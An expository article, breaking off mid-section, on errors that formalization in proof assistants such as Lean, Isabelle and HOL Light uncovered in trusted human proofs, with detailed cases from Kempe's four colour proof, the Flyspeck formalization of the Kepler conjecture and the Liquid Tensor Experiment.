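# What large formalization projects revealed about errors in trusted human proofs

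## Informal proofs, machine-checked proofs and kinds of error

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language so that a computer program, called a proof assistant, can check every inference. Well-known proof assistants include Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL Light. Since about 2005, teams have formalized results including the four colour theorem, the Feit–Thompson odd order theorem and the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. Others have used proof assistants to prove software correct, including the operating system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert. The mathematical projects usually started from an argument that experts already believed, and the teams recorded the errors they found in it.

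*Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2024) compares two senses in which mathematicians use the word "proof". In the formal sense, a proof is a sequence of deductions from axioms, each following a fixed rule, while in the practical sense it is a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader. Nearly everything in the journals is a proof only in the practical sense, an informal proof written in prose for experts who fill in the routine steps themselves. The two senses are connected by the belief that an author could, if pressed, expand every step of an informal proof until only axioms remained, and formalization tests this belief.

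### How an informal proof gains acceptance

The fullest evidence comes from *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024). Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people at publishers, and collected 100 technical referee reports. The editors talked mostly about higher-ranking journals, where they thought referees took more care, so the interviews probably overstate how careful referees are in general.

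Authors are primarily responsible for the correctness of their proofs. Every interviewee agreed on this, though one put the author's share at 100% and the referee's at 85%. Authors know their arguments best, but they are badly placed to see what is missing because mistakes tend to be in the steps that looked too obvious to write out.

The paper then goes to a referee, usually just one. Interviewees estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, although 50 hours was not unusual for some. Referees seldom read line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument and check the places where they expect trouble. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because that was where the difficulty had to be. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper closely and believed the rest. Referees read papers by well-known authors less closely. Of the 13 editors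 whom Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove surveyed in 2010, only about half expected referees to check every detail.

Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates the result. Far more often they find a step they cannot follow, and at first nobody knows whether the problem is in the paper or in the referee's understanding. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles answered most of his questions easily, but one exposed a flaw that Katz had missed while listening to Wiles lecture on the proof. Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year to repair it. Sometimes the author remains convinced, the referee does not, and neither can persuade the other.

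After publication, checking is left to the people who use the result. Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that most discoveries of errors happen at this stage, often by the original author, when someone tries to build on a theorem or prove it another way. Mistakes in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely. They can also survive in heavily used results, because people who cite a theorem usually do not reread its proof.

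In 1970 Noel Baker published a theorem about functions such as $e^z$ that are smooth on the whole complex plane but are not polynomials. It said that each of them has at most one region of a certain self-contained kind. A key step in the proof claimed that if two regions $U$ and $V$ do not overlap and have no holes, then at least one of the sets $f^{-1}(U)$ and $f^{-1}(V)$ falls into separate pieces. About half a century later Duval noticed a flaw in the proof, and Rempe and Sixsmith showed that this step is false. The function $f(z) = e^z + z$ has infinitely many such regions whose preimages are each in one piece. By then, Bayer and colleagues report, other authors had relied on the theorem, and some had adapted and generalized the faulty method. Rempe and Sixsmith proved several of the dependent results by other means, but Baker's theorem and the main results of other papers, some of them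 35 years old, became open questions again.

### How a proof assistant works

Work in a proof assistant begins with a statement, a formula that a person writes in the system's language. The system accepts any well-formed statement, true or not. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives a formula that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false because it allows $a = b = c = 0$. Lean compiles this statement but will not compile any proof of it.

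The proof itself starts as a script, a list of commands called tactics that do things like simplify an expression, split into cases or apply a lemma. Tactics can be elaborate programs with bugs of their own, so the system does not rely on them being correct. Each tactic has to produce a proof term, a complete record of the derivation in a much simpler core language, and a small program called the kernel checks that term. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic cannot by itself turn a false statement into a theorem. Rocq's manual describes the same division of labour and gives its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion, which requires the part that everyone must trust to stay small, however complicated the rest becomes.

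A small kernel also makes it practical to write a second one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker that can verify all of Lean's mathematical library while running 20 to 50% slower than the original. Independent checkers mattered in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts how volunteers rebuilt the proof and ran it through several independently written checkers within about a day.

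Formalization also relies on a library of definitions and theorems that others have already formalized. Lean's library, Mathlib, has over a million lines. A new proof can use anything in the library, but only exactly as stated there, including every hypothesis.

Users can also leave gaps in a proof with the command "sorry", which stands in for a missing argument and which Lean records as an extra axiom. Anyone can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and according to Lean's guide to validating proofs, the list should contain at most the three standard ones. If it contains no others, two possible problems remain: a soundness bug in the kernel, and an unfaithful statement, which differs in meaning from the theorem its readers have in mind.

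### A small example

In *question about Ico*, a thread on Lean's discussion forum, a beginner (He, 2024) asked whether $n - 1 + 1 = n$ is correct for natural numbers and how to prove it. Within half an hour, another user replied that it is not always true. Readers would be unlikely to question this equation in a proof on paper.

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so subtraction has to return a natural number even when the ordinary answer would be negative. Lean's *Natural Numbers* chapter says that if the result would fall below zero, it is zero. So $8 - 20 = 0$ and $0 - 1 = 0$. At $n = 0$, the left side of the identity is $0 - 1 + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1$, while the right side is 0.

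Suppose the user has not noticed this. Lean's library has a lemma, `Nat.sub_add_cancel`, with the conclusion $n - m + m = n$. With $m = 1$ it looks like exactly the right tool, but it carries a hypothesis, $m \le n$. When the user applies it, Lean leaves $1 \le n$ as a goal still to prove, and for an arbitrary natural number no proof exists. The script stops there. The remedy is to put the condition into the statement:

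```lean
theorem h (n : Nat) (hn : 1 ≤ n) : n - 1 + 1 = n :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel hn
```

Here `hn` is the assumption that $n$ is at least 1. The lemma now has what it needs, and the kernel accepts the proof.

Some of this comes from Lean's conventions. Over the integers the identity holds for every $n$, so an author who meant integers has made no mistake. In *Negtive numbers*, Weng (2023), a newcomer, asked whether $0 - 1 = 0$ was a fault in Lean. Henrik Böving answered that the alternative was to make users prove, at every subtraction, that the second number is no larger than the first. The condition $1 \le n$ would then still have come up, but one step earlier.

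Degenerate cases of this sort are common in ordinary prose proofs too. An argument that removes one element, treats the rest and puts the element back fails for the empty set. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, a contributor to *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, points to a proof in Michael Spivak's calculus textbook, which is known for its rigour. The proof begins by choosing two points $a < b$ in an interval, but the interval might consist of a single point. Lamport grants that the sentence belongs to a correct proof, which the reader has to reconstruct and which a proof assistant would require someone to write down.

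### Four kinds of error

A missing edge case and a collapsed theorem are both "errors", and a count that lumps them together is nearly useless. Four terms keep them apart:

- A *slip* is a local mistake, such as a wrong symbol or number, that a reader can correct at once.
- A *gap* is a true claim whose published justification is missing or incomplete.
- A *false lemma* is an intermediate statement that is wrong as published, although the final theorem may still be true.
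- A *false theorem* is a published main result that is wrong as stated.

The words "as stated" matter in the last definition. A paper whose main result was that $n - 1 + 1 = n$ for all of Lean's natural numbers would contain a false theorem, even though adding the hypothesis $n \geq 1$ would make it true.

Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem is the classic case of a wrong proof of a true theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. Kempe supposed that some map needs five colours and took such a map with the fewest possible countries. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Removing that country leaves a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours. Kempe then had to free one of those colours for the missing country.

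Kempe used an operation called an interchange, which starts at a country, say a red one, follows every chain of red and green countries leading out of it, and swaps the two colours throughout. The colouring stays legal. If the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it, one interchange always frees a colour for it. If no red–green chain joins the red neighbour to the green one, a swap starting at the red neighbour frees red. If such a chain exists, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so a blue–yellow swap starting at the blue neighbour frees blue.

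With five neighbours, one colour has to appear twice. Suppose the neighbours are coloured blue, red, blue, green and yellow, in that order. In the hard case, one chain joins the red neighbour to the green, and another joins the red neighbour to the yellow. Kempe made two interchanges. The first turns the blue country between red and green yellow, and the red–green chain stops this interchange from reaching the yellow neighbour. The second turns the other blue country green, and the red–yellow chain stops it from reaching the green neighbour. Blue is then free, and the proof seems complete.

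Each interchange is sound by itself, but the two chains can cross at a red country, and the first interchange may then recolour part of the red–yellow chain that the second relies on. Percy Heawood found this error in 1890, eleven years after Kempe published the proof. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* locates the error in making both interchanges at once, and Sipka notes in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* that Heawood gave a map on which the process fails.

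Kempe's error was a false lemma, the claim that the two interchanges can always be made together. Much of the rest of his proof was sound. Theorem of the Day describes how Heawood, in the same 1890 paper, used Kempe's interchanges to prove that five colours suffice. When five neighbours have five different colours, a single interchange is enough, so the interference cannot arise. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976, still using Kempe's chains, but with a computer and around 1,500 configurations in place of Kempe's few cases. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq in 2005. Kempe's mistake can be stated in one sentence but took 86 years to repair, which is a reason not to judge the seriousness of an error by how small it looks on the page.

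### When errors come to light

People formalizing a proof find many of its problems before the checker runs, because they first have to rewrite it in far more detail than any journal would print. Jonas Bayer, Marco David and Benedikt Stock, who contributed to *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, were students when they began to formalize the theorem behind the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem (no algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation has whole-number solutions). They expected to translate a proof into Isabelle, but they had to supply the arguments behind phrases like "it is easy to see that", and they reworked their definition of a register machine, a simple model of a computer, five times. The trouble was often in lemmas that looked harmless. Writing out the detail deserves as much credit as the machine for errors found at this stage. Lamport recommends a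 similar method that needs no machine, in which the writer expands a proof until everything seems obvious and then goes one level deeper.

A rejected step shows only that the script has not produced a proof. The library may lack a lemma, a convention about subtraction may have interfered, the user may be inexperienced, or the mathematics may be wrong. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, describes a case in which the mathematics was wrong, a sixty-page manuscript arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different perfect squares. The argument used induction on the number of distinct primes of the form $4m + 1$ that divide the entries. Lean accepted the cases with up to two such primes, but not the general step. The manuscript had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of polynomials, but the argument needed their values never to be squares. The first does not imply the second.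 For example, $t^2 + 1$ is not the square of any polynomial, but at $t = 0$ it equals 1, which is a square.

Lean confirmed that the theorem follows if the missing claim holds, but Fukui then had to work out where the manuscript had skipped that claim. Whether the fault is a gap or a false lemma depends on whether the claim is true, which was still unsettled when Fukui wrote. Errors often can't be classified this way until someone does more mathematics.

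A counterexample refutes a specific statement, but not necessarily the theorem that the statement was used to prove. The case $n = 0$ refutes the subtraction identity, the function $e^z + z$ refutes Baker's key step, and Heawood's map refutes Kempe's double interchange, although the four color theorem that Kempe was trying to prove is true.

A finished formal proof is limited evidence about the original paper. The people formalizing a proof can use a different argument from the printed one, and they usually do when they find a bad step. The kernel's acceptance then shows that the theorem and the new proof are correct, but the errors in the printed proof are recorded only in whatever notes the team kept.

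### Proving software correct

The kernel checks proofs about software in the same way. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) gives a recent example. An AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes returns the original at every compression level. The size limit is an explicit hypothesis, like $1 \le n$ above.

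A mathematician formalizing a known theorem starts with an existing statement. For software, someone has to write the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, and it can easily be too weak. For example, a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy the round-trip theorem, so proving that theorem doesn't show that files get any smaller. When a proof attempt fails, the programmer may well repair the program, but a mathematician can't change the objects a theorem describes, such as the prime numbers.

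The theorem concerns a program as Lean's logic describes it, but users run compiled code on a processor. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that applying the conclusion to the compiled program requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. The trusted base is everything that nobody has proved but that must be right for the result to mean what people take it to mean. For a theorem about whole numbers, it can be little more than the kernel, the axioms and the wording of the statement, while for an operating system it also includes the hardware.

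## The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, known as the face-centred cubic packing. Its balls fill $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of the space, or about 74%. Some other arrangements, which stack the same layers with different shifts, are equally dense. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It depended so heavily on computer calculations that its referees could not fully certify it. Hales responded by organizing a formalization, the Flyspeck project, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

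Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, give the statement that the computer checked. It represents a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set $V$ of their centres, so any two points of $V$ are at least 2 apart. For every such $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $r \ge 1$,

$$|V \cap B(0,r)| \le \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2,$$

where $B(0,r)$ is a spherical container of radius $r$ around the origin. The container has $r^3$ times the volume of one ball. Dividing both sides by $r^3$ therefore gives the density on the left, apart from balls that stick out of the container, and $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$ on the right. The term $c/r$ allows for what happens at the container's edge, and it vanishes as the container grows.

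### The 1998 proof

Hales and Ferguson supposed that a denser packing exists. They cut space into specially designed cells, called decomposition stars, which reduced the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its near neighbours. They then recorded the arrangement of the neighbours as a graph, with a node for each neighbouring ball and an edge between balls that are close together. The graph of any counterexample has to satisfy a long list of conditions, and a graph that satisfies them all is called tame. The rest of the proof relied on three bodies of computer code:

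- The first listed all the tame graphs.
- The second took the graphs one at a time and showed that no real arrangement of balls fits them. The constraints on distances and angles are nonlinear, so the program gave each nonlinear quantity a name of its own and ignored where it came from. In a toy example from the 2017 paper, the conditions $x + x^2 \le 3$ and $x \ge 2$ become $x + y \le 3$, $x \ge 2$ and $y \ge 4$, which plainly have no solution. Such systems are linear programs, and the original proof used about 100,000 of them.
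- The third proved about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, most of them in at most six variables, because six edge lengths determine a tetrahedron. It used interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges guaranteed to contain the true value. For $x - \arctan x$ with $x$ between 1 and 2, the simplest version of the method gives a range from −0.11 to 1.22, which does not settle whether the expression is always positive. A refinement that uses derivatives gives 0.108 to 0.927, which does.

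The text of the proof was about 300 pages long. Hales's programs had more than 50,000 lines, and Ferguson repeated many of the calculations with a separate 137,000 lines of C, much of it copied from one program to the next.

### What the referees certified

Hales (2022) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, a retrospective on the project, that a panel of twelve referees worked for years until they "became exhausted and quit". Most of the reviewing took place in a seminar at Eötvös University that ran for three years. Wu-Yi Hsiang had claimed an earlier proof around 1990, and Hales had published counterexamples to it.

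The *Annals of Mathematics* printed an abridged version in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* printed the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) quotes the foreword to the full version, in which the editors wrote that the structure of the proof "makes it hard for humans to check every step reliably". They reported that the assertions the referees had checked in detail were "essentially correct in every case tested", and that the referees were strongly convinced the approach was right. Around the same time, the *Annals* editors issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs, warning that referees might not check the computer part line by line and would instead look at how the authors had guarded against error.

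The referees gave the code much less attention than the text. According to the revision paper, they only glanced at the Java program of more than 2,000 lines that listed the graphs. Reading all the code would have been hard in any case. For example, page 159 of the proof relies on a calculation labelled CALC-821707685, which a search of the website where Hales had posted the code does not find.

### The gap on page 131

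The revision paper, published in *Discrete and Computational Geometry* in 2010, contains a list of errata and one long new argument that repairs a step in the proof of the main estimate. The main estimate is a set of bounds on which the reduction to tame graphs depends.

When the neighbouring balls' centres are projected onto a sphere around the central ball and close pairs are joined with arcs, the arcs divide the sphere into regions. The proof of the main estimate wrongly assumed that every region is a simple polygon, with a single closed boundary that never touches itself. For example, three balls may form an isolated triangle inside a larger region, whose boundary then has two separate pieces.

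Hales and Ferguson claimed on page 131 of the original proof that such cases do not matter. Their idea was to slide the island rigidly across the sphere until one of its corners comes close enough to another ball to create a new arc. The slide does not change the two quantities that the main estimate bounds, and enough slides turn every region into a simple polygon. But they overlooked that a corner $w$ of the island might run up against a ball $v$ that is not visible from $w$ because an existing arc passes between them. The slide would then have to stop, since balls cannot overlap and their centres must stay at least 2 apart, but no new arc could join $v$ to $w$ without crossing the existing one.

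Hales and colleagues closed the gap by proving that this never happens. They assumed that $v$ and $w$ are exactly 2 apart and looked at the edges that pass through the triangle formed by $v$, $w$ and the centre of the central ball, which gave four cases.

Suppose first that two of these edges have no endpoint in common. Each is at most 3.2 long, and its ends are at least 2 from every corner of the triangle. By Pythagoras, every point on the edge is then at least $\sqrt{2^2 - 1.6^2} = 1.2$ from every corner. The part of the triangle this far from all three corners is less than 1.044 across, so the two edges would have to come within 1.044 of each other, which a further lemma rules out.

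All the edges therefore share an endpoint. If there are three or more, successive edges are at least 0.7 radians apart, measured around the line from the central ball to the shared endpoint. This puts $v$ and $w$ at least 1.4 radians apart, which is impossible because two points at distance 2 in this position are less than 1.4 radians apart. The cases with one or two edges need longer arguments about the neighbouring regions. The whole repair takes about thirteen pages, and some of its numerical bounds come from new computer calculations of the same kind as the old ones.

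In the 2017 paper, Hales and colleagues call this the most significant error found in the proof. The claim on page 131 was true, so the error was a gap rather than a false lemma. That part of the proof had already needed attention, since the section just before where the new argument belongs was an addendum to the 1998 preprint.

The gap came to light while Hales was preparing the "blueprint", a new and far more detailed version of the text from which others could write the formal proof. Preparing the text for formalization had led someone to examine a step that was passed over in three years of seminars. No proof assistant detected the gap. Formalization of the blueprint began only in 2008 and was at an early stage when the revision paper appeared.

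News of the gap spread slowly. About five years after publication, Timothy Chow told a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics that he had only recently heard of it. Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, replied that formalizing almost any mathematics turns up small gaps. Paulson (2015), *Gap in the original Hales-Ferguson proof of Kepler*, describes most of them as obvious steps that nobody wrote down, and a few as overlooked degenerate cases. A blocked slide resembles an overlooked case, though thirteen pages is long for a correction of that kind.

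### The other errata

The revision paper lists about 45 errata for a proof that fills 269 journal pages. More than half are slips. On page 121, 0.2274 should be 0.02274. Elsewhere, "start" should be "star", $2t_0^2$ should be $(2t_0)^2$, and an equals sign should be a plus. A wrong decimal place could ruin a proof if later steps used it, but this one was a misprint that did not affect the argument.

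Some entries concern errors introduced during editing. The published version lacks the definition of a quantity called $\delta_{\text{loop}}$, whose two values, 0.12034 and 0.24939, appear in a 2002 preprint. One section is in the wrong chapter. Another passage refers to "the flat quarter", which the text has not introduced, because the passage was moved from its original place. A reader of the journal could not have completed these arguments from the published text, although the authors had the missing material.

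Other entries correct definitions and hypotheses. The proof defines "3-unconfined" twice, once allowing a certain kind of piece and once forbidding it. Section 9 makes an assumption about certain line segments, and Lemma 10.14 then applies the results to segments that may not satisfy it. The proofs in Section 9 also work under a weaker assumption, so changing the wording fixes the problem. A December 2008 draft of the revision paper by Hales and colleagues lists a similar problem with the main estimate. The original proof stated the estimate for whole regions but applied it to smaller ones, which the estimate's proof also covers. A proof assistant rejects such mismatches, which human readers easily tolerate.

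A few entries required new mathematics. The proof of Lemma 10.14 combined two ways of dividing space that nobody had shown to be compatible. The correction replaces one of them. This loses a convenient bound, but a routine calculation shows that the final estimate still holds.

Lemma 16.7 was worse. It concerns a cluster of balls that the proof cuts into two halves, and it relied on an upper bound of 0 for each half. The authors had presented this bound as a direct consequence of Theorem 8.4, but it does not follow from that theorem. The correction splits the problem according to the heights of two corners, meaning their distances from the centre:

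- If either height is above 2.3, a different argument gives a bound for the whole cluster.
- If both are at most 2.3 and at least one is 2.1 or more, a new computer calculation proves the bound of 0 on each half.
- If both are at most 2.1, the correction does not prove the bound. It proves the later lemmas again without using it.

The original step may therefore have been a false lemma, or a true one with an incomplete proof. The errata do not establish which, and the proof no longer depends on the answer.

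The list covers only the text. Hales and colleagues say they also corrected some of the computer code, including typing errors in the lists of inequalities, and recorded those changes in a separate document.

### What checking the code found

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formalized the list of tame graphs first. They rewrote the Java program as a set of equations in Isabelle's logic, proved that it misses no tame graph, ran it through 23 million graphs, and compared the output with the original list. The original list was complete, but it had 5,128 entries, while the verified program produced 2,771. Many of the extra entries were copies of the same graph under different labels. Others were not tame, partly because the Java program had skipped some tests to save time.

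Redundant graphs are harmless because they only give the linear programs more candidates to eliminate, whereas a missing graph could have been a counterexample that nobody examined.

In this first check, Bauer and Nipkow defined a plane graph as one that the program's procedure can draw. They proved that the list contains every tame graph the procedure can draw, but not that the procedure can draw every graph the geometry might produce. Hales later proved the second claim in HOL Light. He remembers the work as very unpleasant, because the program was by then three translations removed from old Java code written without verification in mind.

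The formalization also exposed a bug in the Java program. The 2017 paper traces it to an optimization that exploits symmetry. The program's output for the original 1998 proof was correct because the inputs it happened to receive never triggered the faulty code. But when Hales changed the definition of tameness for the blueprint, the bug caused an early draft to miss two graphs. A referee's glance at the code or a check of the 1998 output would not have revealed the problem.

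Steven Obua's first attempt to verify the linear programs in Isabelle eliminated 2,565 of the 2,771 graphs. It failed on the other 206 because Obua had left out some of the original constraints, and the remaining ones were too weak to produce a contradiction, so the failures were not evidence against the proof. The finished project verified 43,078 linear programs, enough to eliminate every graph.

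The inequalities had seemed the most likely place for errors. The original programs used ordinary floating-point arithmetic and changed the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places to keep the intervals valid. Each change affects every later calculation until the next change. Sean McLaughlin rewrote most of the code in a cleaner form, and the revision paper reports that this increased the team's confidence in the original results. The 2017 paper identifies no false inequality from 1998, but this is weak evidence that they were all correct, since the formal proof uses none of the 1998 collection.

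### A new proof of the same theorem

As Hales added detail to the original argument, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Much of the length came from the decomposition stars. In 2007 Christian Marchal proposed a different way to partition space. Marchal at first seemed to claim a new proof of the conjecture, but the calculations were incomplete and he withdrew the claim. The partition was sound, however, and much simpler to describe. Hales replaced the decomposition stars with it, accepting more cases and longer calculations in return for a shorter text. He spent months reworking the inequalities, and the final collection of them is, in his words, "completely different" from the one in the 1998 proof. The definition of tameness also changed, and the list of graphs grew to 18,762.

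The formal proof completed on 10 August 2014 therefore establishes the Kepler conjecture by an argument related to the 1998 one but not identical to it. In the 2017 paper, Hales and colleagues write that "we cannot assert that the original proof has been formally verified" to be free of error, and they add the same caution about the original code. A Cambridge University Press blog post, *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, overstated the result when it announced that the paper "completely resolves the question of whether the proof is valid". The formal proof settles that the theorem is true, but the 1998 proof may still contain slips, gaps or false lemmas. The thirteen-page repair to the 1998 proof also remains an informal argument.

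The project's best-known count comes from the 2017 paper, which reports that the team corrected "hundreds of small errors" in the proof during formalization. The paper gives no list and does not separate errors in the published proof from errors in drafts of the blueprint, which the team was revising as they formalized it. The number fairly indicates how many small faults a long, careful text contains, but not how many got past the referees. The 45 or so published errata are closer to a count of those, though they include only errors people noticed before the old text went out of use.

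Hales estimates that the formalization took about 20 work-years, as the team had predicted when the work was half done. The proof scripts total about half a million lines. The main part of the verification runs on a laptop in about five hours, and the tame graphs and linear programs take less than a day each. The inequalities, split into more than 23,000 smaller ones, took about 5,000 processor hours on a cloud service. A second run at Radboud University gave identical results. An anonymous referee also reran every part of the verification, which none of the twelve original referees could have done with the 1998 proof.

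### Two proof assistants

One link in the formal proof relies on human checking. Bauer and Nipkow worked in Isabelle, while everyone else's finished work is in HOL Light. No available tool could transfer the graph classification to HOL Light, partly because the Isabelle proof obtains some of its theorems by running compiled code, which HOL Light's kernel does not permit. The team therefore translated the statement of the classification and every definition it uses by hand, and made the result an assumption in HOL Light. HOL Light has proved that the conjecture follows if the inequalities hold and the translated classification is true. Separate HOL Light sessions proved the inequalities, but the match between the translated classification and the Isabelle original rests on people comparing the two sets of definitions.

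If the translation had changed the meaning of "tame", for example, Isabelle would have proved one statement while HOL Light assumed another, and neither kernel would have detected the mismatch. The team had good reasons to think this had not happened. Both systems generate their list of graphs from the same file. The logics are closely related, and each graph has at most fifteen nodes, so the classification is in principle a finite calculation that must give the same result in both systems. Some definitions differ slightly, such as what each system returns for the first element of an empty list, but the proof never uses those cases. In the 2015 preprint of their paper, Hales and colleagues called the hand translation their greatest vulnerability to error, but noted that it involves no mathematical reasoning.

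In 2022 Hales still described the translation of the tame graph definitions from Isabelle to HOL Light as "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". By then Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison had produced a second, partly automatic translation, and Alexey Solovyev had estimated that HOL Light could check the whole classification of tame graphs in about 3,000 hours. Someone still had to confirm that the two translations agreed.

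## The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, asked for a machine check of a theorem he had developed with Dustin Clausen of the University of Copenhagen. The proof was in *Lectures on Analytic Geometry*, the notes for a course in Bonn in the winter of 2019–20, and had never been through a journal. The resulting project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, therefore tested Scholze's confidence in his own proof rather than peer review. Twelve referees, by contrast, had worked on the Kepler proof before anyone formalized it.

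### Why Scholze wanted a check

Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) describes how Scholze found the proof in one week of July 2019, working almost entirely in his head. By Thursday one piece was missing. He finished on Friday despite a hangover, because he doubted that he could reconstruct the argument from memory after a weekend away. He wrote it down in November but was still unsure that it was right.

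*Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, 2023), a set of slides by the project's leader, quotes the ten reasons Scholze gave for wanting a formalization. One was "I think nobody else has dared to look at the details of this". Study groups around the world were reading his work with Clausen, but as far as he knew they had all stopped short of this proof. He also expected other mathematicians to use the theorem without checking its proof, so a mistake could stay hidden for a long time. According to Bayer and colleagues, he suspected that ordinary referees would not check the proof closely either.

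Scholze knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. In selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, he had twice received full marks for an incorrect solution. Later, some top mathematicians accepted his proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory, before a fatal mistake turned up. He wrote that being 99.9% sure was not enough for a theorem as important as the one on liquid vector spaces.

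### The theorem

Let $0 < p' < p \le 1$ be real numbers, $S$ a profinite set and $V$ a $p$-Banach space. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Ext}^i(\mathcal{M}_{p'}(S), V) = 0 \quad \text{for all } i \ge 1.$$

A profinite set is a limit of finite sets. One example is the set of all infinite strings of decimal digits, with ten possibilities for the first digit, a hundred for the first two, and so on. A $p$-Banach space is a complete vector space in which multiplying a vector by a number $a$ multiplies its size by $|a|^p$. When $p = 1$, it is an ordinary Banach space, the standard setting of functional analysis. $\mathcal{M}_{p'}(S)$ is the space of $p'$-measures on $S$. On a finite set, such a measure assigns a real number $x_s$ to each point $s$, and its size is $\sum |x_s|^{p'}$. The definition extends to profinite sets by taking limits.

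The group $\mathrm{Ext}^1(A, B)$ classifies the ways to build a larger object that contains $B$ and leaves $A$ when $B$ is divided out. If the group is zero, the only way is to put $A$ and $B$ side by side. The higher Ext groups record similar obstructions for longer constructions.

Clausen and Scholze propose condensed abelian groups as a replacement for abelian groups with a topology, a notion of which elements are close together. Topology and algebra combine badly. For example, the real numbers can be given a topology in which no two distinct numbers are close. The map from this group to the ordinary reals that sends each number to itself is continuous, preserves addition and matches the elements one to one, but its inverse is not continuous. Unlike topological groups, condensed groups have a quotient that records the difference between the two topologies.

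Scholze and Clausen also needed a kind of complete real vector space that stays complete under the usual operations of algebra. Ordinary Banach spaces fail because two of them can combine into a space that is not locally convex, a basic requirement in much of functional analysis. Scholze and Clausen instead allowed exponents below 1, which leads to "liquid" vector spaces. The theorem implies that kernels, quotients and extensions of liquid spaces are also liquid. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023) expresses this by calling the real numbers with their liquid vector spaces an "analytic ring".

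The theorem lets mathematicians do much of functional analysis by algebra, with the difficult estimates confined to one proof. It had hardly any applications in December 2020, but Clausen and Scholze (2026), in *Condensed Mathematics and Complex Geometry*, now build on liquid vector spaces to treat Serre duality and the Hirzebruch–Riemann–Roch theorem, two central results about complex spaces. Scholze (2026), in an updated version of the lecture notes, calls their definition of analytic spaces an abandoned stepping stone, but the liquid theory from the first half of the course is still in use.

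### The work in Lean

Scholze identified Theorem 9.4 in the notes as the part he was unsure about. It concerns sequences of groups $C^0 \to C^1 \to C^2 \to \cdots$ in which applying two maps in a row always gives zero. Such a sequence is exact if every element that maps to zero comes from the group before it. Theorem 9.4 is a version of exactness that keeps track of sizes. Each group comes in a family, one for every scale $c$, with maps that restrict elements from larger scales to smaller ones. Given an element $x$ at scale $kc$, the theorem provides a $y$ from the previous group, at scale $c$, such that

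$$\| x|_c - dy \| \le k \, \| dx \|,$$

where $d$ is the map to the next group. If $x$ nearly maps to zero, then it nearly comes from $y$, and $k$ limits the loss. The constant $k$ may depend on how far along the sequence $x$ is, but it must work for every $S$ and every $V$.

Johan Commelin, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Freiburg, spent a month formalizing the statement of Theorem 9.4 and then opened the project to others. About 15 people contributed. Commelin posted lemmas on a discussion board, volunteers took the ones that suited them, and Scholze answered questions. According to the Lean community's *lean liquid* page, the finished proof of Theorem 9.4 was announced on 28 May 2021.

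Deriving the main theorem from Theorem 9.4 took another year. The contributors had to formalize a general theory of Ext groups, the basic properties of condensed abelian groups, and several spaces of measures. They finished on 14 July 2022, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022).

The final statement relies on more than 1,000 definitions, and both Commelin and Scholze consider it unrealistic to check them all by hand. The team therefore wrote five short files of examples to show that the main objects behave as mathematicians expect. Scholze gained his confidence during the first half of the project, when he could see Commelin following the notes line by line and catching "a number of small slips". The second half did not increase his confidence, which he said was already at 100%.

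### What was wrong

In June 2021 Scholze answered questions about the project on the Xena blog. He wrote that the proof was correct "up to some usual slight imprecisions", but one of them had him "sweating a little bit" for a day.

That problem concerned quotient norms. The proof repeatedly divides a group $M'$ by the image of another group $M$, which puts two elements of $M'$ in the same class if they differ by an element of that image. The quotient norm of a class is the infimum of its members' sizes, meaning the largest number that none of them goes below. The class may have no member of exactly that size. For example, if the sizes are 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on, the quotient norm is 1.

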